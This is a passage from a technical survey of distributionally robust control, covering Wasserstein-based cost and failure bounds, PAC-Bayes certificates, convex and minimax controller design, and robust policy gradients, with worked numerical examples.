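A wider ramp reduces the last term, but more training runs then count as near misses. The designer can try several widths and keep the smallest bound.

Suppose the tank with k = 0.5 and T = 3 has a rim 2 above the target level. In training, 90% of runs are calm, with a margin of 2, and 10% have a surge of size 1, with a margin of 1. No training run fails. The highest level has Lipschitz constant 1.15. At ρ = 0.2, a width of 1 bounds the failure probability by 0.23, and a width of 2 bounds it by 0.1 + 0.115, or about 0.22. Using the ramp's average instead of the near-miss probability lowers the second bound to 0.165, because each surge run then counts as one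 half.

Blanchet and Murthy's formula gives the exact worst case, which is 0.164. The most harmful shift moves the runs closest to failing first. A surge run needs an extra disturbance of length 0.89 to reach the rim, while a calm run needs 1.74. Pushing all the surge runs over the rim uses 0.089 of the radius, and the remaining 0.111 is enough to push over calm runs that make up another 6.4% of all runs. When D does not concentrate probability at particular distances from failure, as it does here, Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case failure probability equals the probability, under D, of coming within a certain distance of failure. That distance is set so that moving every run within it to failure uses exactly the whole radius.

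Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's method computes the worst case by convex optimisation when the ambiguity set is centred on recorded trajectories and the safe set is defined by linear inequalities. The requirement that the tank's level stay below the rim is one such inequality, because each level is a linear function of the disturbances.

These bounds are weak for very rare failures. Certifying a failure probability below 0.001 for the tank with m = 1 would require a radius below 0.0009, even if no training run came near the rim. Limiting the W₂ distance can tighten the bound. A run with margin at least m can fail only if its disturbance moves by at least m/L_h, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of such a move is at most (L_h ρ/m)². With m = 1 and a W₂ radius of 0.2, the bound for the tank falls from 0.23 to 0.053.

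### Single runs and larger shifts

The bound Lρ limits an average over many runs. In the tank example that nearly reaches the bound of 0.48, one run in 100 has a cost of about 35. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a run with a cost of 10 or more is at most 0.48/10, or about 5%, but it does not rule out such a run.

A designer who cares about bad runs can bound their average cost instead. The conditional value-at-risk at level β is the mean cost of the worst fraction β of runs. Kuhn and colleagues prove that a shift within W₁ radius ρ raises this mean by at most Lρ/β, and that the bound is exact for convex costs with unrestricted disturbances. For the tank, the worst 5% of training runs have an average cost of 1.27. At ρ = 0.2 the worst case is 1.27 + 1.74 × 0.2/0.05, or about 8.2. The guarantee weakens as β shrinks because the shift can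 be concentrated entirely on those few runs. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* extends exact results of this kind to general measures of risk.

Bounding the cost of each run requires a stronger assumption. The distance W_∞(D, D′) is the smallest number r such that disturbance trajectories from D and D′ can be paired with no pair more than r apart. If W_∞(D, D′) ≤ ρ, the cost of each deployment run exceeds that of its training counterpart by at most Lρ. The worst-case expected cost is then found by taking the highest cost within distance ρ of each training disturbance and averaging the results. Kuhn and colleagues point out that adversarial training of neural networks minimises this same quantity. However, the assumption excludes rare large surges unless ρ is as large as the surges.

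A certificate computed for one radius does not cover distributions outside that radius. If the tank's designer certifies a cost of 0.48 at ρ = 0.2 and the true shift is 0.5, the expected cost can be as high as 1.0. If L holds for all disturbances, a designer who learns of the larger shift can put the new distance into the same formula.

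## Guarantees from a finite number of training runs

The finite-sample correction accounts for the difference between the expected cost under D and the average cost over n recorded trajectories. Its size depends on how much the cost varies, how many trajectories there are, and how freely the designer chose the controller after seeing them.

### Choosing a controller after seeing the data

Take a controller that the designer fixed before collecting any data. Its costs on the n trajectories are independent draws whose mean is the expected cost. Suppose also that the cost is sub-Gaussian with constant σ, which means that

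E exp(λ(c(w) − E c(w))) ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every number λ.

Roughly, large deviations from the mean are no more likely than for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the training data,

expected cost under D ≤ sample average + σ √(2 ln(1/β)/n).

If the entries of the disturbance w are independent and normal with standard deviation s, a standard concentration theorem gives σ = sL, where L is the Lipschitz constant, regardless of the number of entries. In the tank with k = 0.5 and T = 3, L is 1.74, so noise with s = 0.1 gives σ = 0.174. With 100 trajectories and β = 0.05, the correction is 0.043.

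Suppose the designer compares 1,000 controllers and keeps the one with the lowest sample average. Any of them could have been chosen, so the bound has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Dividing the failure probability equally among them replaces ln(1/β) with ln(1000/β). If all have the same σ, the correction rises to 0.077. This method fails for a gain that can take any value, or for the weights of a neural network, because the number of candidates is infinite.

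PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the count of candidates with a measure of how much the data narrowed the choice. Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a prior π₀, a probability distribution over controllers. After seeing the data, the designer chooses a posterior π, usually one that gives more weight to controllers with low sample cost. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) measures how much the posterior differs from the prior, and the correction grows with it.

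Despite their names, the prior and posterior need not be related by Bayes' rule. Boroujeni and colleagues explain that the rule wouldn't help here, because the recorded noise doesn't depend on the controller and so has the same likelihood under every controller.

For the tank, let the prior be uniform over gains from 0 to 1. A posterior that is uniform from 0.45 to 0.55 has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, from this prior. Narrowing the posterior to a width of 0.01 raises the divergence only to 4.6, but a posterior consisting of a single gain has infinite divergence, so the standard guarantee is for a controller drawn at random from π.

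### The bound with sampling error and shift

Herceg and Antunes combine the shift penalty with a PAC-Bayes theorem by Casado and colleagues for costs that have no upper limit. Let K be a controller drawn from π, with Lipschitz constant L(K) and sub-Gaussian constant σ(K). With probability at least 1 − β over the training data, the average over K of the worst-case expected cost is at most

E[sample average of K] + ρ E[L(K)] + √( 2 E[σ(K)²] (KL(π‖π₀) + ln(n/β)) / (n − 1) ).

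The worst case is over all deployment distributions within W₁ distance ρ of D. It is taken for each controller K before averaging over K, so the worst distribution can differ between controllers. The inequality also holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the designer can choose π by minimising the right-hand side.

The proof averages each controller's Lρ bound over the posterior, then uses the sample and Casado's theorem to bound the average expected cost under D.

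In the tank example, with the posterior from 0.45 to 0.55, n = 100 trajectories, β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the average cost is about 0.22, the shift penalty is 0.35 and the sampling correction is 0.08. The bound is their sum, 0.65. With 10,000 trajectories, the sampling correction falls to 0.009 while the shift penalty stays at 0.35.

For a linear system, the matrix M determines σ as well as L = ‖M‖. If the disturbances are Gaussian with covariance Σ, then σ = ‖MΣ^½‖, which allows for correlation between time steps. If the disturbance trajectory never exceeds length r, then σ = r‖M‖/2 works for any distribution. The second value can be much larger. For example, a disturbance trajectory with 22 independent entries of standard deviation 0.02 occasionally reaches length 0.15. A limit of 0.15 would give σ = 0.075L, compared with 0.02L from the Gaussian formula.

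Either way, the designer needs to know the covariance of the noise under D or a limit on its size, which the sample average does not provide. Underestimating either one makes the certificate invalid. The trajectories must also be independent of each other, although the disturbances within one trajectory need not be.

Herceg and Antunes contrast the controller-dependent penalty ρL(K) with earlier PAC-Bayes work on robot policies by Majumdar and colleagues, who measured the mismatch between training and testing with f-divergences. Majumdar and colleagues' allowance for mismatch is the same for every policy, so it cannot help in choosing between them.

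### The double-integrator test

Herceg and Antunes used a double integrator for the test described at the start, in which the ordinary bound failed after a shift in the mean but the robust one held. The horizon was 10 steps, so each disturbance trajectory had 22 entries, two for the starting state and two for each step. The entries were independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02. The failure probability was 0.05 and the radius was 0.08. The policies trained with the robust bound also had lower average cost on the shifted data than those trained with the ordinary one.

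The radius ρ is large for this system. A typical noise trajectory has length 0.02 × √22, or about 0.094, and ρ allows the whole distribution to move by 85% of that. A mean shift of 0.08, spread evenly over the entries, moves each one by 0.85 standard deviations. So it's not surprising that a bound with no allowance for shift failed, or that the robust bound held for a shift chosen inside its radius.

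A causal linear policy for this system has 110 free parameters. If the prior gives each a standard deviation of 1, as in the experiment, and the posterior reduces it to 0.1 without moving the mean, the divergence is about 199. If L varies little over the posterior, the sampling correction is then 0.135L with 10 trajectories and 0.013L with 1,000. It falls below the shift penalty of 0.08L at about 27 trajectories, after which a more accurate radius helps more than additional data.

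The computed values were also estimates, since Herceg and Antunes approximated the averages over the posterior with 24 random samples. A strict certificate would need either exact averages or another correction for that approximation.

### Quadratic costs and a single controller

In a June 2026 sequel, Herceg gives a bound for the squared cost of a single fixed controller, but the bound does not account for distribution shift.

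The squared cost ‖Mw‖² of a Gaussian disturbance is not sub-Gaussian, because very large values are too likely. But an upper bound on the expected cost fails only if the sample average comes out too low, and a cost that cannot be negative can only fall so far below its mean. Herceg therefore needs a bound on exp(λ(mean − cost)) for positive λ only, and its expectation is always finite. For zero-mean Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the expectation is at most exp(λ²V), where V is the sum of the squared entries of MΣMᵀ. Choosing the best λ gives the sampling correction

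2 √( E[V] (KL(π‖π₀) + ln(n/β)) / (n − 1) ).

V measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies the noise, so this correction also penalises sensitive controllers.

Herceg then replaces the random controller with a fixed one by averaging closed-loop maps. This is possible because the System Level Synthesis constraint is linear, so the average of achievable maps is also achievable, and a controller that produces it can be computed. Averaging the feedback gains would give a different controller. M is affine in the free parameters, so the expected squared cost is a convex quadratic function of them. The cost of the average map is therefore no higher than the average cost over the posterior. The calculation still uses the posterior to keep the divergence finite, but the designer deploys a single controller.

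The same argument shows that the shift bound does not need a randomised controller. For a fixed disturbance, ‖Mw‖ is convex in the free parameters. Taking expectations, and then the worst case over distributions, preserves convexity. The controller for the average map therefore satisfies the bound of Herceg and Antunes, although they state it only for random draws.

Herceg's experiment used another double integrator with a horizon of 10, noise variance 0.1 in every entry, and 110 free parameters. The comparison was between minimising the sample average alone ("plain fitting"), adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters (ridge regularisation), and minimising the new bound. Test costs are averages over 20 random seeds, each with 5,000 new trajectories:

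| Training trajectories | Plain fitting | Ridge | Bound minimised | Certificate for the last controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164.01 | 4.96 | 3.22 | 97.51 |
| 20 | 84.37 | 4.47 | 3.23 | 44.48 |
| 40 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.24 | 22.57 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 11.19 |
| 400 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 5.68 |

With fewer trajectories than parameters, plain fitting can fail badly. The average of 164 has a standard deviation of 489, so a few very poor seeds account for most of the average. Ridge regularisation prevents these failures, but minimising the bound gave a lower cost than ridge on every seed up to n = 100. At n = 400, the three methods give nearly the same results.

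The last method's cost hardly changes between 10 and 400 trajectories, which suggests that the data contributed little to its success at small n. At n = 10, its measured sensitivity V was 0.85 to two decimal places for every seed, so the training data barely affected the controller. This is probably because Herceg estimates the unknown covariance Σ from the data, then adds the same large safety margin to the variance in every direction. The margin is calculated from an assumed limit on the noise variance. For a 5% failure probability, it is about 1.0 at n = 10, ten times the true variance.

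At that size, the method in effect designs for noise that is equally strong in every direction, and the simulated noise was of that kind. The assumed variance limit was also exactly right. A version that used the true covariance instead had a slightly higher test cost at n = 10 (3.28 against 3.22), which fits this explanation. Noise concentrated in a few directions would be a harder test.

The controllers perform much better than their certificates guarantee. At n = 10, the certified cost is 30 times the measured cost, and uncertainty about the covariance accounts for 87 of the 94 units between them. At n = 400, the certified cost is 1.8 times the measured cost, so the certificate could be useful in practice.

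A designer can make Herceg's certificate account for a shift by applying the earlier W₂ bound for squared costs, which can be written as (√J + Lρ)². With J = 5.68 and Lρ = 0.5, the certificate rises to 8.3. Herceg doesn't take this step, but it requires no new statistical argument.

### Neural controllers and capped costs

Neural controllers lose the linear structure that made these calculations possible. The bound of Boroujeni and colleagues covers nonlinear systems and applies to a single controller K drawn from the posterior. In exchange, it requires a cost that never exceeds a known limit C, and it assumes that the training and deployment distributions are the same. For any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − β over both the data and the draw of K,

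expected cost of K ≤ sample average of K + [ln(π(K)/π₀(K)) + ln(1/β)]/λ + λC²/(8n).

The ratio π(K)/π₀(K) is how much more probable K is under the posterior than under the prior. The average of its logarithm over the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The posterior that minimises the average bound is proportional to π₀(K) exp(−λ × sample average cost of K), so the ratio falls exponentially as this cost rises.

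Most control costs have no upper limit, so Boroujeni and colleagues replace a cost c with C tanh(c/γ), which is nearly proportional to c while c is well below γ and levels off at C. The certificate then bounds the average capped cost. It puts no limit on the original average, because a run that costs 10γ and one that costs 1,000γ both count as C. Rare runs with very high costs, which produce the worst case in a W₁ ambiguity set, add almost nothing to the capped average.

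In their main experiment, two simulated robots must pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or the walls. The dataset has 32 random starting states. The controllers have about 900 parameters and are performance-boosting networks, so every draw from the posterior is stable. On 500 new runs, networks trained on the sample average alone had collision rates of about 5%, compared with less than 1% for controllers drawn from the posterior. The 5% figure is very uncertain for one architecture, the recurrent equilibrium network, with a 95% interval of 6 points either side. For the other, a state-space model, the rate was 4.6% with an interval of only 0.2 points either side.

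Certifying these controllers was harder than improving them. With C = 1, β = 0.1 and λ chosen as Boroujeni and colleagues recommend, the terms that don't involve the prior add up to √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). At n = 32, this sum is 0.19, about twice the measured cost. With the original prior, the full bound was above 1 for up to 128 trajectories, which is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 1.

Splitting the data improved the bound. One part is used to improve the original prior, and the rest is used to compute the final posterior and the bound. The theorem still applies because the new prior doesn't depend on the second part. All the bounds were below 1, even with four trajectories in total, and the test costs of the 100 controllers drawn in each case stayed below the corresponding bound.

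This bound is easy to extend to a distribution shift if the closed loop has a known Lipschitz constant L. Since tanh has slope at most 1, the capped cost has Lipschitz constant at most CL/γ, and a shift of W₁ distance ρ adds at most CLρ/γ to the bound. However, performance boosting's stability guarantee does not provide such a constant.

### Ambiguity sets that need not contain D

When trajectories have many entries, an ambiguity set centred on the recorded trajectories needs a large radius to contain D. The covering argument used earlier for the unit cube shows that D is more than 0.025 in W₁ from a sample of 1,000 trajectories of the 22-entry noise in the double-integrator test.

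However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the set's containing D is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. It's enough that, for every controller the designer might choose, the worst-case cost over the set is at least the expected cost under D. For one linear controller fixed in advance, the worst-case cost over a set of radius ε is the sample average plus Lε. A radius of 0.0015 then gives a valid bound with 95% probability, even though the set almost certainly does not contain D.

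Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended this idea to whole families of decisions with general cost functions. The required radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and a small error of order 1/n remains. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remaining error for smooth costs. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, then did the same for continuous costs that need not be smooth. The main assumptions are:

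| | Distance | Disturbances | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | W₁ | Tails no heavier than Gaussian | Lipschitz |
| Gao | W₂ | A stronger condition, which Gaussian noise meets | Lipschitz gradient |
| Azizian and colleagues | W₂ | Confined to a bounded convex set | Bounded, with smooth derivatives |
| Le and Malick | General, including W₁ and W₂ | Confined to a bounded set | Continuous |

The cost ‖Mw‖ of a linear loop meets Gao's W₁ conditions but not those of Azizian and colleagues, because it has a kink where the weighted trajectory is zero. The squared cost is smooth and fits either W₂ result, depending on the disturbances. Gao's W₂ condition rules out even the tank's simplest training law, in which each run is either calm or has a surge of size 1, because a small change in the frequency of surges produces a disproportionately large W₂ distance.

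The cost of a neural controller with ReLU activations generally has kinks, so the guarantee has to come from either Gao's W₁ result or that of Le and Malick. The cost meets the continuity requirements if the policy and the plant are Lipschitz, the controller's weights are bounded, and the run is finite. The indicator cost for failure meets none of these requirements, but the ramp that replaces it can satisfy the W₁ conditions.

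Assuming that disturbances are bounded is realistic for many physical systems but excludes Gaussian noise. Le and Malick suggest truncating unbounded distributions. Truncating at a high enough limit barely changes D, but the limit also applies to D′, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger disturbances, such as a rare surge that never occurred in training.

When disturbances are bounded, the useful radius also has an upper limit. Azizian and colleagues define a critical radius beyond which, for at least one controller, an adversary can move all the probability to the disturbance with the highest cost. The worst-case expected cost then equals the maximum cost, whatever the training data. Suppose the tank with k = 0.5 is calm in every training run and no disturbance trajectory can be longer than 1. At a W₂ radius of 1, the worst-case expected cost is 1.74, the same as in classical robust control.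 The theorems therefore require a radius well below the critical one, as well as enough data.

Azizian and colleagues also account for distribution shift explicitly. If sampling error requires a radius of ρₙ, a set of radius ρ around the sample covers every deployment distribution within √(ρ(ρ − ρₙ)) of D. With ρ = 0.2 and ρₙ = 0.05, it covers shifts of up to 0.17, compared with 0.15 from subtracting the two radii.

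"Dimension-free" refers only to the dimension of the disturbance. The radius in Gao's general bound still grows roughly with the square root of the number of controller parameters. For the 110-parameter policies with the same 22-entry noise, and a parameter set of diameter 1, Gao's formula gives a radius of about 0.026 at n = 1,000, which is no better than the radius needed to contain D, at least 0.025. At n = 100,000, the formula gives 0.003, while containing D still takes at least 0.018. For some problems, Gao also derives radii that depend less on the number of parameters, or not at all.

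The exact results are harder to turn into numbers. Le and Malick's radius is α/√n, where α depends on a constant that they can estimate for linear and logistic regression but not in general. The known part alone makes α more than 48 if no cost exceeds 1 and their measure of the family's complexity equals 1, so a radius of 0.2 requires more than 57,600 trajectories. These theorems justify reducing the radius in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, but a designer who needs a numerical guarantee for a linear controller will usually do better with PAC-Bayes or Gao's W₁ bound.

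## Training a controller against the worst distribution in the set

Up to this point the policy was fixed, and the task was to bound its worst-case cost. Training against the worst case puts that calculation inside the search for a policy. The designer solves

min over policies of [ max over D′ in the ambiguity set of the expected cost under D′ ].

This minimax problem is usually described as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution in the set that maximizes the policy's cost. If a solver finds both the inner maximum and the outer minimum, the resulting policy has the lowest certificate of any policy in the family.

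The adversary's best answer is sometimes known in advance. For a linear loop with cost ‖Mw‖, a W₁ set around the recorded trajectories and disturbances that can take any value, the inner maximum is the sample average plus ‖M‖ρ. The minimax problem then becomes ordinary training with a penalty on sensitivity:

minimise (1/n) [‖Mw₁‖ + … + ‖Mwₙ‖] + ρ‖M‖.

Both terms are convex in the closed-loop maps, so a solver can find the global minimum. Minimising the PAC-Bayes bound of Herceg and Antunes works similarly, but that bound has a further term for sampling error. The inner maximum takes more work to handle with squared costs, physical limits or nonlinear policies.

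### A convex program for linear systems

*Distributionally robust infinite-horizon control* (Brouillon, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a linear plant that runs indefinitely, with a quadratic cost and noisy sensors that measure only part of its state. The designer has n recordings, each with T + 1 steps of plant disturbances and sensor noise.

The first step is to make the infinite horizon finite. Brouillon and colleagues consider only closed-loop maps in which a disturbance has no effect after T steps. Such a loop is automatically stable, and its state and command at any time depend only on the last T + 1 disturbances. They also assume that every window of T + 1 steps has the same distribution. The long-run average cost then equals the expected cost of a single window,

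E[wᵀQw], where Q = MᵀM.

Here w is the window of disturbances and M is the weighted closed-loop map, as before.

Next comes the adversary, who may choose any window distribution within W₂ distance ρ of the recordings. For a fixed controller, the duality used earlier turns this maximum over distributions into a minimum over one price λ:

λρ² + (1/n) [s₁ + … + sₙ], where sᵢ = sup over w of { wᵀQw − λ‖w − wᵢ‖² }.

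The penalty λ now applies per unit of squared distance, and sᵢ is the highest value the adversary can reach from recording i, counting the cost minus the penalty for the move. If λ is below the largest eigenvalue of Q, the adversary can increase this value without limit by moving further, so sᵢ is infinite. Above that eigenvalue, sᵢ = λ wᵢᵀ(λI − Q)⁻¹Qwᵢ.

Suppose the cost is w² for a scalar disturbance w, the only recorded value is w₁ = 1, and ρ = 0.2. The multiplier that minimizes the bound is λ = 6, which gives 6 × 0.04 + 1.2 = 1.44. The adversary reaches exactly this cost by moving the disturbance from 1 to 1.2.

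Because the inner problem is now a minimum too, a solver can choose λ and the controller together. The definition of sᵢ becomes the condition that the matrix

[ sᵢ + λ‖wᵢ‖²  λwᵢᵀ ]
[ λwᵢ  λI − Q ]

has no negative eigenvalues, which is a convex constraint on sᵢ, λ and Q. The remaining obstacle is that Q depends quadratically on M. Brouillon and colleagues make Q a free matrix and require only that Q − MᵀM have no negative eigenvalues, which is again a convex constraint. This relaxation loses nothing, since a larger Q can only raise the objective. Together with the linear System Level Synthesis constraints, these conditions form a semidefinite program. It has one matrix condition per recording, so it grows with n, but the designer solves it only once, before the controller runs.

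When the disturbances have physical limits, the program gives an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact if the average squared distance from the recordings to the limits exceeds ρ². In the example with one number, if w cannot exceed 1.1 in size, the true worst case is 1.1² = 1.21. The program gives 1.24, which is closer than the 1.44 obtained by ignoring the limit.

Brouillon and colleagues also add safety limits on states and commands. For each limit, the average excess in, say, the worst 10% of cases must be zero or negative under every distribution in the set. This keeps the probability of breaking that limit at or below 10%. The reformulation of these constraints is exact even when the cost bound is loose, so a loose bound can raise the controller's cost but cannot make the controller unsafe or unstable.

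The design is more cautious than it needs to be. The windows overlap, so the first disturbance in one window is the second in the window that began a step earlier. The ambiguity set includes a distribution that this overlap makes impossible, one that shifts only the first entry of every window. The worst distribution for the cost can also differ from the worst one for a safety limit, although only one distribution can occur.

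The experiments used a double integrator as the plant, 100 recorded windows of 30 entries each, and a ρ of about 0.32. One test drew 1,000 random distributions at fixed distances from the recordings. The robust controller's average cost was not clearly different from the cost of a controller designed with ρ close to zero, but the robust controller broke the safety limits slightly less often. Brouillon and colleagues explain that a random change in 30 dimensions is unlikely to resemble the worst one.

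A second test changed the noise systematically, by moving probability from one peak of its distribution to another or by changing the distribution's shape. The non-robust controller's performance now deteriorated quickly as the distance grew. The distributionally robust controller never broke the safety limits, and neither did a classical robust controller. The classical controller's cost was higher than the distributionally robust controller's under small shifts and lower under shifts close to ρ.

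### An adversary who moves at every step

In Yang's game, where the adversary picks a new distribution at every step, dynamic programming splits the minimax problem into single steps. Let P₀(x, u) be the nominal distribution of the next state when the state is x and the command is u, and let r be the radius at each step. The robust Bellman equation is

V_t(x) = min over u of max over P of E[ cost(x, u) + V_{t+1}(x′) ],

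where the next state x′ follows P, and P is within Wasserstein distance r of P₀(x, u). The calculation starts from the final cost V_T and works backwards. It relies on a property called rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice at one step, state and command puts no restriction on the choices at any other. It also needs a cost that adds up over the steps. The squared cost does, but its square root, the usual rollout cost here, does not.

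For the tank with k = 0.5, take no disturbances in training and let the cost be the sum of the absolute levels, |x(0)| + … + |x(3)|. The policy is fixed, so only the maximum remains. With a W₁ radius of r at each step, working backwards gives

V₃ = |x|, V₂ = 1.5|x| + r, V₁ = 1.75|x| + 2.5r, V₀ = 1.875|x| + 4.25r.

If the tank starts on target and r = 0.1, the worst-case expected cost is 0.425. Suppose instead that the adversary picks the distribution of the whole trajectory and has a single budget of 0.3, with distance measured as the sum of the changes at the three steps. Unlike the step-by-step adversary, this one can use the whole budget on the first inflow, which affects three levels and adds 1.75 to the cost per unit of change. The worst-case expected cost rises to 0.525.

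The two kinds of set also differ in how much an early disturbance can reveal about later ones. Suppose that the first disturbance is 0 in training and the second is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In deployment, the first disturbance is +0.01 whenever the second will be +1, and −0.01 whenever it will be −1. This moves the trajectory distribution by only 0.01, but the first disturbance now reveals the second, whose conditional distribution is a distance of 1 from the nominal one. A step-by-step set excludes this change unless its radius is at least 1.

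Rectangularity can make the adversary unrealistically flexible. A sensor fault might raise the tank's level by the same amount at every step, but the adversary can raise it when the tank is too full and lower it when the tank is too empty.

*Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) distinguishes adversaries that perturb the next state from those that perturb the noise driving the system. When the adversary perturbs the noise, the best policy depends on whether the adversary sees the current command first. If it doesn't, the best policy is usually random, because the adversary could anticipate a predictable command.

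### How a positive radius smooths the value function

A computer has to store V on a grid or in a neural network, which is difficult if V has infinitely steep parts. Lipschitz dynamics and a Lipschitz reward do not rule these out, as an example from Wang and Blanchet shows. The state lies between 0 and 1 and doubles at each step until it reaches 1:

f(x) = min{2x, 1}.

In one version of the example, which has only one possible action, the reward is zero for x up to ½ and √x − √½ above that, and the discount factor is √½, or about 0.71. The total discounted reward is then V(x) = √x, which is infinitely steep at 0. Halving the starting state delays every reward by one step, so it multiplies the value by about 0.71 rather than 0.5.

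Suppose an adversary who wants a low reward can shift the next state's distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to r. From any state below r/2, the next state would otherwise be below r, so the adversary can move it to 0. A state at 0 stays there and earns nothing. The robust value is therefore zero from 0 to r/2, which removes the infinitely steep part.

Wang and Blanchet prove that this smoothing occurs in all discounted problems with non-negative rewards whose models satisfy Lipschitz and growth conditions. In these problems, every positive radius r makes the robust value function locally Lipschitz. Their bound on its slope grows as 1/r as r shrinks. In the example, the bound is about 41 at r = 0.1 and 400 at r = 0.01.

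A Kullback–Leibler set has no such effect here because the next state is certain, so the set contains only the nominal distribution and the value function remains √x. When the adversary perturbs the noise instead of the next state, the theorem also requires, roughly, that a change in noise can compensate for a change in state. The tank satisfies this condition because inflow adds directly to the level.

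The theorem concerns the best worst-case value as a function of the starting state. It makes that function easier to approximate, but it does not give L for any particular policy.

### Policy gradients for nonlinear policies

With a neural policy, the designer cannot use the convex program or compute an exact minimum over commands, so they adjust the policy's parameters by following a gradient. This is difficult because the worst distribution changes with the policy, sometimes abruptly.

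Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and its cost is |θ + w|, with w = 0 in training. Over a W₁ set of radius r, the worst-case cost is |θ| + r, so θ = 0 is best. At θ = 0, pushing w up and pushing it down are equally harmful. A gradient step computed for only one of these pushes moves θ in the opposite direction, away from 0, which increases the worst-case cost.

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) shows how to differentiate the worst-case value in the step-by-step game. When the value is a cost, its rate of change in a given direction is the largest rate found by holding each of the currently worst distributions fixed in turn. In the example, this rate is +1 in both directions, which correctly identifies θ = 0 as a minimum.

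When the worst distribution is unique at every step, and some regularity conditions hold, the ordinary policy-gradient formula applies with two changes:

gradient = E[ sum over t of G_t(x, u) ∇ log π_t(u | x) ].

Here π_t(u | x) is the probability that a randomised policy chooses command u, and G_t(x, u) is the worst-case future cost after that choice. The expectation is over runs under the current worst-case distribution rather than the nominal one. That distribution already maximises the expected cost, so its response to a small change in the policy has no first-order effect and does not need to be calculated.

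For systems with finitely many states and commands, Hafsi and colleagues turn this result into an algorithm with a convergence proof. Each ambiguity set is then a polytope, so a worst distribution always lies at one of finitely many corners. The algorithm looks for a direction that improves the policy against every corner that is close to worst. Every such update improves the worst-case value. When no good direction remains, the algorithm uses a stricter definition of "close" and continues. The limit points of the policies at which the definition is tightened are stationary, meaning that no small change in the parameters gives a first-order improvement, though a distant policy may still be better. The number of combinations of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states and steps, so the exact method suits small problems.

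For larger systems, Hafsi and colleagues propose an actor–critic method. One neural network approximates the worst-case value and another approximates its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. For each sampled next state, the method searches for the most harmful replacement. They do not prove convergence for this version, which combines errors from sampling, both networks and the search.

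One of their tests is a betting game. The state is the number of heads in 10 coin tosses, and the policy bets that the next 10 tosses will give more heads or fewer, or abstains. A correct bet earns 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. The learned policies were:

| Radius at each step | States in which the policy abstains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | All |

These policies match those from earlier work by Neufeld and colleagues. The final bet is easy to check by hand for a fair coin. With 3 heads showing, the next count is higher with probability 0.83, so betting on "more" looks attractive. At a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move all 0.21 of the probability of 4 heads to 3 heads, and has enough budget left to move another 0.15 from 5 heads to 3. The chance of winning then falls to 0.48, so abstaining is better.

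DRAGEN, an older method introduced by Ren and Majumdar in 2021, avoids calculating gradients of the worst-case value. It is meant for robots that face new environments, such as a gripper handling objects with unfamiliar shapes. It trains a generative model that encodes each environment as a short list of numbers. It then uses gradient ascent on those numbers to raise the robot's cost, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and trains the policy on the resulting environments. The policies generalised well in simulation, and a real gripper performed better than with domain randomisation, a standard method that varies the training environments at random. However, the ambiguity set is defined by distance in the model's encoding, which need not correspond to any physical distance.

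### Which methods keep a guarantee

Only an upper bound on the inner maximum gives a certificate. In the dual problem, any multiplier λ gives such a bound, provided that the search for each sᵢ is guaranteed to find the global maximum. Any single distribution in the set gives only a lower bound, since a worse one may exist. DRAGEN generates environments by gradient ascent, which can stop at a local maximum, so a policy that performs well in all of them may still do badly on other distributions in the set.

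| Method | Inner maximum | Guarantee over the ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|
| Convex program of Brouillon and colleagues, unrestricted disturbances | Exact | Cost bound, the lowest for linear policies with the chosen memory |
| The same program with physical limits | Exact or too high | Cost bound, but perhaps not the lowest |
| Robust Bellman equation, finitely many states and commands | Exact | Lowest worst-case cost in the step-by-step game |
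| Exact policy search of Hafsi and colleagues | Exact | Cost bound, but the policy may be only locally best |
| Their actor–critic method | Approximate | None |
| DRAGEN | Approximate, from below | None |

A designer can still certify a policy from the last two rows after training. If L has a proven upper bound, the certificate "training cost + Lρ" is valid however the policy was trained, though the training method affects how low it is.

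### The price of robustness

A robust controller gives up some performance under the true distribution compared with an "oracle" controller, which is designed with full knowledge of that distribution. Martin and Belgioioso bound this loss for linear systems with quadratic costs, zero-mean disturbances and a W₂ set around the recorded data.

As in the earlier W₂ calculation, only the second-moment matrix matters, which for zero-mean disturbances is the covariance matrix. Let b² be the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. Every distribution in the set has a covariance within ρ(2b + ρ) of the sample covariance in operator norm. In the scalar case, the standard deviation can rise from b to at most b + ρ, so the variance rises by at most 2bρ + ρ². If the true distribution is in the set, its covariance is therefore within 2ρ(2b + ρ) of every other member's.

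Three comparisons complete the argument. The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost. That is at most the oracle's worst-case cost, because the robust controller minimises the worst case. And the oracle's worst-case cost is close to its true cost, because the covariances are close. The result is

true cost of robust controller ≤ true cost of oracle × [1 + 2ρ(2b + ρ)/m],

where m is the smallest eigenvalue of the true covariance.

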